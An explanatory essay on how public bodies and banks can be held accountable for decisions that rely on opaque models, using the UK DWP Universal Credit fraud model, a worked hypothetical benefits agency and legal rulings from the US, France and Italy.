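# Accountability of decision-support systems whose automated components are opaque

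## Decision support, opaque components and the duty to answer

A decision-support system consists of the people, rules and software that together produce a decision, with the software supplying a score, a flag or a recommendation. Benefits agencies use such systems to look for fraud, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, banks to judge loan applications and employers to sort job candidates. The automated component is usually a model that turns data about a case into an output. It is often opaque, meaning that neither the staff who act on its output nor the person whose case it is can inspect or follow it. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how this affects accountability, which is roughly the duty of whoever makes a decision to explain and justify it to somebody with the power to respond.

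### One request, from data to appeal

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 public record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a system of this kind. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The benefit's computer system sends data about the claim to a model that DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier advances, and the model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests classed as high risk go to a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines them. A claimant who is refused can appeal in the usual way and can also ask again.

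As a precaution, DWP does not show the employee a risk rating or disclose that a model picked the case, and it mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little from a referral alone. The department calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and writes that a human makes every payment decision. Yet in the same record it compares the delay on referred requests with the delay on requests "that are approved automatically". The human decision therefore seems to apply to the referred requests, while the rest go through unless another fraud check stops them.

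Most of this system lies outside the model. People chose the training data, decided what counts as high risk and wrote the guidance that the employee follows. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) similarly argues that developers, the people who compile databases on offenders, the staff who run the software and parole board members all contribute to the outcome of parole cases, and that the algorithm has no effect without them.

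### A benefits agency and its fraud model

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a fraud model from a supplier that keeps the model's workings secret. The agency receives 10,400 claims a month, of which 400 are fraudulent. The model flags 600 claims, and a caseworker decides each flagged claim. The honest claimants fall into two groups of equal size, and the model wrongly flags 4% of group A and 2% of group B.

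| Claims in a month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Honest, group A | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Honest, group B | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,800 | 10,400 |

By the usual standards this is a useful model. About 4% of all claims are fraudulent, compared with 50% of flagged claims, a thirteenfold improvement over picking at random. (DWP says its own model does around three times better than a random control group.) But half of the flagged people have done nothing wrong, so a caseworker who refused every flagged claim would deny 300 honest people their money each month, while paying every one would mean the model had achieved nothing. The caseworker must therefore tell the two halves apart without knowing why the model flagged these claims.

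An error rate of a half is plausible. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), described how the state's unemployment agency hired an outside firm in December 2020 to search nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud. The agency stopped payment on 1.1 million of them without warning the claimants, who then had to prove their identity. At least 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. In the invented agency, by contrast, a caseworker considers each flagged claim before it is refused.

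### Three sources of opacity

A model can be opaque even when its supplier keeps nothing secret. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's technical illiteracy, and the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Training a machine-learning model adjusts a large number of internal values until its outputs fit past cases. Nobody wrote those values down as rules, and reading them one by one may not reveal anything a person would recognise as a reason.

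Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, similarly divides opacity into proprietary, complex and natural types, and proposes a remedy for each. His categories are close to Burrell's but do not match them exactly. Her first category includes state secrets, whereas his is mainly about owners protecting an investment. Her second is the observer's lack of skill, whereas his is the complexity of the system itself, which may have grown by accretion until only specialists can follow it. For both writers, the practical question is who could remove the obstacle.

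Secrecy ends when the holder of the secret discloses it, voluntarily or under compulsion. The invented agency could have made disclosure a condition of the purchase, and a court could order the supplier to produce the model. Chesterman gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced partly on the basis of a risk score. The company behind the software treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had arrived at the score. A public body can also hold the secret itself. DWP's record lists no third party, yet the department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and even the scale of its use, citing the law-enforcement exemption in the UK's freedom of information law. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, put the number of people the model profiled in a single year at around one million in *Secretive DWP Welfare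 Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. The group objects to both the profiling and the secrecy.

The holder of a secret can also disclose it to one body and withhold it from everyone else. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU and EEA EFTA citizens in the UK, obtained data and information from DWP, partly on a site visit, and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A claimant cannot find out as much. This finding does not establish how the model treats foreign nationals, because a model can produce different results for two groups without taking group membership as an input. DWP's statistics, discussed below, show that non-UK nationals were referred more often.

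Lack of expertise is, in principle, the easiest of the obstacles to deal with. As Chesterman notes, courts and governments routinely call on experts. An agency can also train its staff or hire people who can read a model. But some systems are opaque even to a good expert with full access. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its own programmers could not explain. For such systems, he sees room for new forms of explanation, for accepting that some machine-made decisions have no explanation, or for keeping machines out of certain decisions. An agency can avoid this kind of opacity only by choosing a simpler model before the purchase.

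These obstacles can also occur together. A court might order the supplier to hand over the fraud model, the agency's lawyers might be unable to read it, and the expert they hire might read it and still be unable to tell a claimant why it flagged her. The source of the opacity still matters for accountability, because secrecy and the purchase of a model that no expert can follow are both choices, and a forum can ask an agency to justify its choices.

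### What it means to answer

The standard definition of accountability comes from Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrow meaning with seven elements. These elements apply to the benefits agency as follows.

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The agency is the actor; the forum may be a tribunal, an auditor or a committee of the legislature.
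2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. The obligation can be legal or informal, but an agency at liberty to keep quiet is not accountable.
3. The actor must explain and justify. Handing over statistics or a press release falls short.
4. The subject is the actor's conduct. This takes in the purchase of the model and the staffing of the caseworkers' office as well as each refusal.
5. The forum can pose questions, for instance about what evidence the caseworker had besides the flag.
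6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences, such as the reversal of a decision, a fine, a resignation or a bad week in the newspapers.

Scholars have long disagreed about the last element, consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if nobody ever imposes any, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He also allows someone other than the body hearing the account to impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce anything but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

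Transparency and public consultation often pass for accountability, but they fail this test. An agency can publish a model's code without any particular body examining it or asking about it. Consultation before a system goes live gives people a say but doesn't oblige anyone to justify anything afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, because a minister can direct an agency through orders and budgets without asking it to explain itself. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, though actors who expect awkward questions tend to behave differently in advance.

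DWP's fraud model shows the difference between publishing information about a system and answering for it. In its published documents, the department says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. Its most senior official then wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines public spending (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, published by Civil Service World, reports that MPs learned the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected. These were the first public figures on the model's effect, according to the article. They are compatible with the department's earlier claim but much easier to judge.

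Johnson, who builds on Bovens, thinks the model itself cannot be the actor, because an algorithm cannot hold an obligation, respond to interrogation or face consequences, whereas the people and organisations that design and use it can. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use the term differently, holding that an artificial agent can be accountable because its operators can modify or delete it. That supplies at most the seventh element, and the third and fifth are still missing. Johnson also amends Bovens on a point that matters for suppliers. Bovens's definition describes settled practices, in which both sides accept that an explanation is due. She argues that an actor who denies owing an explanation does not escape accountability by doing so, and that public demands for one can help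 to create the duty.

A forum must also decide which official or firm should appear before it. This can be difficult because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member, or each individual in proportion to their part. Courts often choose the organisation, so they do not have to find an individual culprit. If the organisation bought the model, the supplier's staff are also among the contributors.

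Accountability is different from moral responsibility, which concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Lechterman cites Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done without being to blame for it. For example, the head of the benefits agency may have to explain a wrongful refusal that she neither caused nor could have foreseen. Lechterman also distinguishes answering to whoever delegated a task from answering to the people one's conduct has harmed. An agency can do one well and the other badly, as when a minister is fully satisfied with the fraud model but the 300 honest claimants have nobody to ask.

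Legal liability is narrower still. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, and the law imposes it for conduct, for example as compensation or a penalty. A supplier can pay compensation under a settlement without explaining anything. Conversely, Bovens notes that most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal prosecution, at least in part, and those bodies still have to answer to parliaments and auditors.

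### Before the decision, on appeal, and across the whole system

People who call for "human review" of automated decisions may have any of three activities in mind. They catch different errors.

The caseworker reviews the 600 flagged claims one file at a time before a decision, and can clear all 300 honest claimants before they lose anything. The caseworker never opens the 9,800 other files, so this review does not find the 100 undetected frauds. The caseworker also cannot tell from any single file that honest people in group A are flagged twice as often as those in group B.

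Review on appeal starts only when a claimant objects. It brings in a forum that, unlike the caseworker, is independent, and that can reverse the decision. But if only one wrongly refused claimant in ten appeals, nine errors in ten never reach the tribunal. To appeal, people need to know that a decision was made, on what grounds, and that they can challenge it. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study of Universal Credit's digital design by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, found inconsistent notification of decisions, inadequate reasons and inaccurate statements of appeal rights. None of these faults involves an opaque model, but each would keep a model's mistakes from reaching a tribunal.

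Review of the whole system compares rates across many cases. The gap between 4% and 2% is visible only at this level, and checking a random sample of unflagged claims would also reveal the missed frauds (about one in every 98). DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, made a similar comparison. It used a year of advances to compare how often the model referred people in each group with how often those referrals proved correct. The model referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were also more often right. In some other age groups, it referred more people and was right less often. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then rejected their requests no more often. DWP decided to keep the model running and retrain it.

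That analysis did not require looking inside the model, but it did depend on the reviewers. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee has refused the payment, so any mistake the employees shared would look like accuracy in the model. The department was also examining itself. In California, by contrast, the Legislative Analyst's Office did its review for the legislature, and recommended that lawmakers reject further contracts for the software that had flagged the 1.1 million claims.

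### The question and four answers

Can a benefits agency account for refusing someone's claim if its fraud model cannot be inspected, and how much does the caseworker add to that account?

One view is that an institution is responsible for its decisions whatever tools it uses. Johnson finds this view in the principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, under which institutions are responsible "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how their algorithms work. Others argue that a person is owed the reasons for a decision against her, and that the decision has not been justified if the system cannot show them. A third view is that the whole process should be open to review, from the purchase and the training data to the appeals, with the model's inner workings as one item among many. Others rely on the human reviewer, as DWP does, and hold that responsibility stays in place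 as long as a person with the authority to reject the model's output makes the final decision.

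## The view that the institution answers, whatever tools it uses

When a benefits agency refuses a claim, the refusal is the agency's act. A legislature gave the agency the power to refuse claims, and the duty to justify refusals comes with that power. The agency may use a caseworker, a consultant's report or a fraud model, but it cannot transfer the duty to any of them. A flag from the model does not by itself justify a refusal. The head of the agency still has to explain why the agency bought the model, what evidence there is that it works and what staff do when it flags a claim.

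Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, defend a version of this view for US government agencies. They note that even when no official handles an individual case, people design the system, choose to use it and can choose to stop. A court or legislature can ask about these choices without examining the model's internal workings.

But an agency can easily accept responsibility in general terms. If it took the blame for every mistake but could explain none of them, it would fail Bovens's test. The case for using opaque components depends on how much an agency can explain about a decision when it cannot explain how the model works.

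### Opacity as somebody's choice

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that an institution can explain a great deal about its use of an opaque model. Whoever puts a model into service has decided that it is fit for some purpose and must have had grounds for that decision. A forum can examine those grounds however complicated the model is. It can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them and how anyone knows that the finished system does what it should. Engineers in safety-critical fields already prepare for such questions by writing an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the software works as intended. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for an operator to apply a learning method to data without asking what the result should capture.

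Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. The correlation might be strong because good clothes go with higher incomes, but clothes do not make anybody creditworthy, and a borrower could exploit the rule by dressing up. Kroll thinks a lender should catch and reject such a model during validation, when it checks that the model is fit for its purpose. The lender could do this without a separate explanation of each loan decision.

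Secrecy is also a choice the institution makes. Bloch-Wehba observes in *Access to Algorithms* that governments often refuse to disclose their methods on the ground that they are proprietary. Coglianese and Lehr reply that agencies can write contracts that clarify or waive trade-secret protection. They describe this as the chief recommendation of Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*. Agencies can also build models themselves.

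An obvious objection is that Kroll has changed the question, since a claimant who learns why the agency chose the model still does not know why it flagged her. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to follow, but he considers individual explanations a poor remedy because they overlook unequal effects on groups, and a plausible explanation can persuade people to believe a wrong output. Those are good reasons to want more than individual explanations, but they do not show that the claimant can do without one.

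His argument also depends on records. He writes that information about a system's design almost always exists, but he calls poorly documented development "remarkably common" and admits that the people who need the records usually cannot get them. He also thinks records do not guarantee accountability, because the authorities may have all the data they need and still fail to act.

### What counts as an adequate reason

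Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two meanings of open government. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what officials are doing, through open meetings, published documents and requests for records. "Reasoned transparency" requires officials to explain their actions by connecting the facts they found to the rules and purposes they serve. An agency can provide either kind without the other. For example, it could keep its model's code secret and still give a good reason for refusing a claim.

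American law requires less disclosure and fewer reasons than critics of opaque models tend to assume, according to Coglianese and Lehr. Freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and law-enforcement methods. An agency needs almost no reason for choosing whom to inspect, provided it does not discriminate unlawfully, but it must give legal and factual reasons before imposing a penalty. Judges defer most to an agency when its reasons depend on technical predictions.

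They then take the hardest case, in which the model's output alone determines the decision. They argue that to show the decision is rational, the agency need only disclose the outcome the model predicts and the model's objective function, which is the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise. To show that its procedure is fair, the agency must also disclose how accurate the model is. The invented benefits agency could disclose all three. Its model predicts whether a claim will prove fraudulent. The objective function might count one missed fraud as heavily as three wrongly flagged honest claims, a ratio that somebody chose and that a legislature can dispute. On accuracy, the model catches three frauds in four, and half of its flags are wrong.

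But Coglianese and Lehr also describe fair procedure as giving people enough information to correct errors. A claimant who knows only the model's purpose and error rate cannot tell whether there is an error in her case. A list of the variables and the data held on her, which satisfied the Wisconsin court in the Loomis case, would let her spot a wrong address or somebody else's income, but not a mistake in the way the model combines accurate data. Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion is also about what American law requires. They say that good government takes more than complying with the law, so a parliamentary committee can ask for more than a judge would.

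Kroll disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr about causation. He wants validation to favour models that capture causal mechanisms, so he would reject the model that relies on clothes. Coglianese and Lehr say that an agency need not show any causal link, or even an intuitive one, between the data and the outcome. Medicine offers some support for their position.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

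Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials justify a prescription when they show that patients who take the drug do better than those who do not.

Treatments based on good explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at a higher rate. Supporters of this view argue that if trials are a better guide than theory in medicine, an agency may use a model that has been shown to work before anyone can say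 why it works.

The benefits agency could run such a trial by sending its caseworkers some randomly chosen claims along with the flagged ones, as DWP does with its control group. About 23 of 600 randomly chosen claims would be fraudulent, compared with 300 of the 600 that the model flags. By using the model, the agency would therefore find about 277 more frauds and investigate about 277 fewer honest people with the same number of investigations.

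A trial supports only the use that it tested. One neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home because of this ranking would have put them in danger. Similarly, evidence that a fraud model is good at choosing files for a caseworker does not show that the agency can safely refuse the claims that the model flags. The agency should also measure what happens to claimants after staff act on the flags, since a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if staff misread its output.

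Critics object that a trial justifies a policy but doesn't explain the individual outcome. A patient can usually decline a drug, can stop taking it if it makes her unwell, and stands to benefit if it works, whereas the claimant did not ask for the fraud check and gains little from it. Defenders can answer that every prescription applies evidence about a group to one person, often one who differs from the people in the trial, and that a less accurate way of choosing files would also rely on group evidence while subjecting more people to checks. This answer is convincing for checks, but it does much less to justify a refusal, because the agency's own evidence shows that a flagged claimant is as likely to be honest as not.

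### Officials who cannot explain themselves

An agency that gave up its model would again rely on caseworkers to identify suspicious claims, and nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain. An experienced officer may distrust a claim without knowing why, while a colleague approves the same one. London reports in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction. They also undervalue actuarial methods, which derive predictions statistically from recorded facts, despite robust evidence for these methods.

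Institutions already tolerate opacity in human decisions. Kroll notes that people will accept a human decision-maker's justification even when it has nothing to do with how she reached the result. Coglianese and Lehr explain that American courts ordinarily may not probe an official's mental processes and look only at the reasons the agency has given. Anyone who insists on seeing a model's inner workings is therefore asking for more than these courts ordinarily ask of officials.

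Still, a tribunal can question a caseworker. It can ask whether she noticed a second bank account, or show her a new document and see whether she changes her mind. It cannot question a model in this way. Defenders of this view may reply that the caseworker's answers are unreliable, since people can usually find several respectable reasons for a decision they have already made. They may add that the agency's officials will answer the tribunal's questions, and can run the model on altered data as often as the tribunal likes.

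These replies overlook that questioning an official commits the agency to a stated reason. Suppose the caseworker says she refused the claim because it came without a tenancy agreement. That may not be what first made her suspicious, but the tribunal can compare that reason with the rules, and the claimant can defeat it by producing the agreement. Courts can ignore an official's private thoughts because they can examine the justification she gave, but they have no justification to examine when a system flags a claim without giving a reason.

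### Models that banks buy

Banks also rely on models whose workings they cannot inspect, and their supervisors advise them on how to manage these models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on banks' use of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models and most conventional AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

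The regulators accept that a supplier may withhold a model's code, data and methodology, but hold that the principles of good management still apply. Validators should assess the model's design and assumptions, which may require comparing it with other models if its theory is hard to evaluate. They should also compare its outputs with what later happened, and the bank should keep monitoring it as its customers and markets change. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are competent, independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed.

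This guidance comes closest to a working example of an institution answering for an opaque component, but the regulators write that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They add that they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from badly managed models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance. The rules for newer systems are unsettled. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic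 AI.

The comparison is also weak because mistakes affect banks and benefits agencies differently. The regulators define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A bank whose model misjudges borrowers loses money on bad loans and forgoes the profit on good ones, so it has its own reasons to validate the model. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the claimant appeals.

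A small agency may also be unable to validate a model even if it wants to. Suppose an agency receives a tenth of the claims in the running example. Each month its model flags 60 claims and passes 980, ten of them fraudulent. Unlike a bank, which finds out which of its borrowers default, the agency would have to investigate unflagged claims to find these frauds. If staff investigated 98 of them, more than the total number flagged, they would expect to find one fraud. They would need many months to estimate how much fraud the model misses, and by then the supplier might have changed it.

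The agency could pool its cases with those of similar agencies, pay an outside validator or require the supplier to provide its test data as a condition of purchase. Coglianese and Lehr warn that many agencies lack the expertise to make the choices that go into a model, and that even those that hire contractors need enough in-house expertise to ask the right questions. If the agency can do none of these things, it has no grounds for believing that the model works, and on Kroll's reasoning it should not use the model. The bank regulators generally let small banks use risk management suited to their size. That leniency is hard to extend to small benefits agencies, because a wrongful refusal harms a claimant just as much when the agency is small.

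### Full disclosure to a few

Somebody outside the agency has to check what it says about its model. De Laat (2017) considers who this should be in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. He starts from the position that everything should be open to everyone and then considers the objections. Published datasets could expose private information. Tax evaders who learned that large charitable donations arouse suspicion could stop making them, and companies would lose their competitive advantage. He concludes that, for the time being, only oversight bodies should have full access to data and models, under a duty of secrecy and on the public's behalf.

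This would suit the benefits agency well. An auditor could examine the supplier's model and the data behind it without teaching anyone how to cheat. The IMA's visit to DWP was a limited version of this arrangement. But claimants would have to trust an overseer whose work they could not see. The overseer could reduce this problem by publishing its findings and the model's error rates, and a legislature could question the overseer about how thoroughly it had examined the system.

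Full access to a model is of limited use if the overseer's experts cannot understand it either. De Laat argues that accountability is then reduced to a technical check on accuracy. He therefore prefers models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate, and he wants affected individuals to receive a full explanation of decisions about them. He agrees with defenders of the institutional view that the public need not see the model, but he does not think an agency's general account of it is enough for the person whose claim was refused.

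### A committee and a claimant

Suppose the head of the benefits agency appears before a legislative committee while the model remains sealed. She can justify the purchase by pointing out that 600 checks now uncover 300 frauds instead of 23. She can say who decided how many false alarms to accept for each fraud caught, and how the agency tested the model before relying on it. If the agency has followed up its refusals, she can also say how many of the 300 honest people flagged each month went on to lose money.

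The committee would probably press her on why honest people in group A are flagged twice as often as those in group B. She could give the figures and say whether the agency meant to retrain, replace or keep the model, but she might be unable to say which features of the data cause the gap. The committee could still judge her, because continuing to use a model with a known disparity is a decision she has to defend, whatever the cause.

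A claimant who has lost her benefit wants to know why. If the caseworker found undeclared income in her bank statements, the agency can give her that reason, which does not depend on the model. Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to have little legal difficulty when officials have sufficient reasons of their own. If the caseworker found nothing and refused the claim because the model had flagged it, Coglianese and Lehr would say that the model determined the outcome, even though a person signed the letter. The agency could then tell the claimant what the model is for, what data it holds about her and that half of flagged claims are fraudulent, but not which facts about her had led to the flag. She would therefore not know what to disprove on appeal.

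## The view that a decision needs reasons the system can show

People who hold that a decision needs reasons think the benefits agency must account to each claimant as well as to a committee. The head of the agency may have satisfied the committee about the purchase, the tests and the error rates, but a claimant cannot learn from any of that whether the agency has made a mistake about her. On this view, an agency that cannot say why it refused her claim has not accounted for the refusal, however well it has accounted for the model.

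### Notice, a hearing and the price of an expert

Under the American guarantee of due process, the state must warn people before it takes away a benefit and let them contest the decision. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automation weakens both protections. A proper notice tells people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it decides. Citron reports that automated systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without prior notice. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so reviewers could not reconstruct the reasons for a decision. In 1988, a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices deficient because they did not tell claimants they had broken a rule of thumb.

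People who do not know the grounds of a decision are less likely to ask for a hearing, and have little to say if they get one. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to assume computers are right. Courts usually disqualify an officer for bias only if she has a personal connection with the people before her, so an officer who always believes the computer still counts as impartial. An expert could weaken that belief by explaining the program. But under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra procedure against its cost to the government. Citron expects them to find an expert too expensive.

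She thinks this calculation goes wrong for software. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine the fraud model, and the claimant has lost $2,000. The expense is hard to justify for that claim alone. But if the expert finds a fault that costs 20 honest people $2,000 each every month, repairing it saves 240 people $480,000 in the first year. By contrast, a full hearing for a suspended schoolchild, which the Supreme Court declined to require in 1975, costs a school about the same each time.

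This argument fits the systems Citron studied better than it fits a learned model. Programmers had distorted written rules when coding them, and an expert could find the faulty rule and correct it for every later case. If nobody can say which of a learned model's internal values are at fault, the agency has to retrain it, and the new version may make different mistakes. Citron's point about notice becomes stronger, though, because an agency that acts on such a model alone has no reasons to put in the notice.

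Officials investigate some kinds of error more readily than others, and reasons also help to correct this bias. Citron observes that officials might well study the algorithm if a terrorist got past the "No Fly" list, but probably would not if the list stopped a four-year-old. A benefits agency that saves money by wrongly refusing claims similarly has little incentive to look for those errors. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) want people to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorise them, and regulators to be able to test the scoring systems.

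### What people do with reasons

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes a moral argument that does not depend on American law. She starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their conduct to those rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. She thinks this interest is weighty wherever an institution, such as a benefits agency, has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.

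Vredenburgh argues that an interest supports a right only if the interest is under threat and the proposed protection is necessary and does not impose too great a burden. To show that explanations are necessary, she compares them with evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule behind a decision and why the institution thinks the rule is appropriate.

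Her right requires only a high-level description of the rules and free experts who can help people use it. An agency would not have to reproduce the model's calculations for every claimant, which would cost too much and few people could follow. Caseworkers used to provide some of this help. After Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, a state senator complained that people who received a notice reading "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which document was missing.

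Vredenburgh would allow an institution to make decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler model that approximates it. But when the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply with the rules. When people compete for a benefit, such as a job, more abstract explanations may be enough.

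An agency may use an opaque model to flag claims for possible fraud. If it refuses a claim only when it finds undeclared income, claimants can understand the rule and obey it, whatever led the agency to check the claim. If a flag is enough for a refusal, the model is in effect the rule, and nobody knows how to comply with it. The right to explanation is therefore a much stronger objection to automatic refusal than to using an opaque model to choose which claims to check.

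Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several versions of this right and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people don't have it. One version it considers is the one our claimant needs, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

Another argument concerns how the agency treated the claimant, regardless of whether she could use its reasons. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, refers to work by Grant, Behrends and Basl on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration. Suppose the model flagged the claimant because of her postcode, and she had in fact committed fraud. The result would be correct, but she could still complain that the agency had refused her claim without considering anything she had done. An agency that does not know which facts led the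 model to flag her cannot tell whether this complaint is justified. However, a caseworker who examined her circumstances afresh could give her due consideration even if the flag had no good basis, so the duty does not require a fully readable model.

This argument also limits what an agency can justify by its results. The trial described earlier found that using the model spares many honest people an investigation, which benefits claimants as a group. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off. On that reasoning, reducing needless investigations does not justify refusing a claim without explanation.

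### Two courts that asked for reasons

France's Constitutional Council came close to adopting this view in 2018, when it reviewed a law allowing public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The law's challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so officials would not know which rules they had applied.

The Council upheld the law but set out the safeguards such decisions require. The public body must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, tell the person its main characteristics. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. The algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health records. The Council also held that the body must have enough control over the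 algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. The body therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

These conditions are stricter than anything Coglianese and Lehr found in American law, and they apply to more than self-revising software. A neural network that stays fixed after training does not change its rules, but a public body that could not explain the network's output in detail would still break the Council's requirement. The ruling leaves a large gap because it covers only decisions based exclusively on an algorithm. The benefits agency could keep its opaque model if a caseworker made the final decision, and how much protection remained would depend on what the caseworker did.

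In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a program that had assigned schoolteachers to posts around the country. Teachers complained that it had sent them to places they had not asked for, with no visible reason. The court held that an algorithm used for an administrative decision must be "knowable". People must be able to learn who wrote it, how it was designed, what data it takes, how it reaches a decision and what priorities it applies, in terms that they and a judge can understand. In a second ruling that December, the court added that suppliers could not use commercial confidentiality to withhold this information, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

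The assignment program followed rules that people had written, so the state could comply by disclosing and explaining them. Disclosure would not be enough for a model that even its builders cannot follow. If the court applied its principle strictly to such a model, a public body would have to use a different model.

European data protection law supports a similar view, but less clearly. It entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* reports that lawyers have disputed whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in 2025 in a credit-scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

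### Models that people can read

The simplest way to give reasons for a decision is to use a model that people can interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, proposed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model nine times in ten, one person in ten receives a false account without being able to tell. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well.

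One of Rudin's example models has three rules. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program that produced Eric Loomis's secret risk score. Loomis could have checked each rule against his own record.

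Whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy depends mostly on the data. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of facts such as age, income and length of claim. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The interpretable models add up a separate contribution from each fact, so a person can plot how each fact affects the result.

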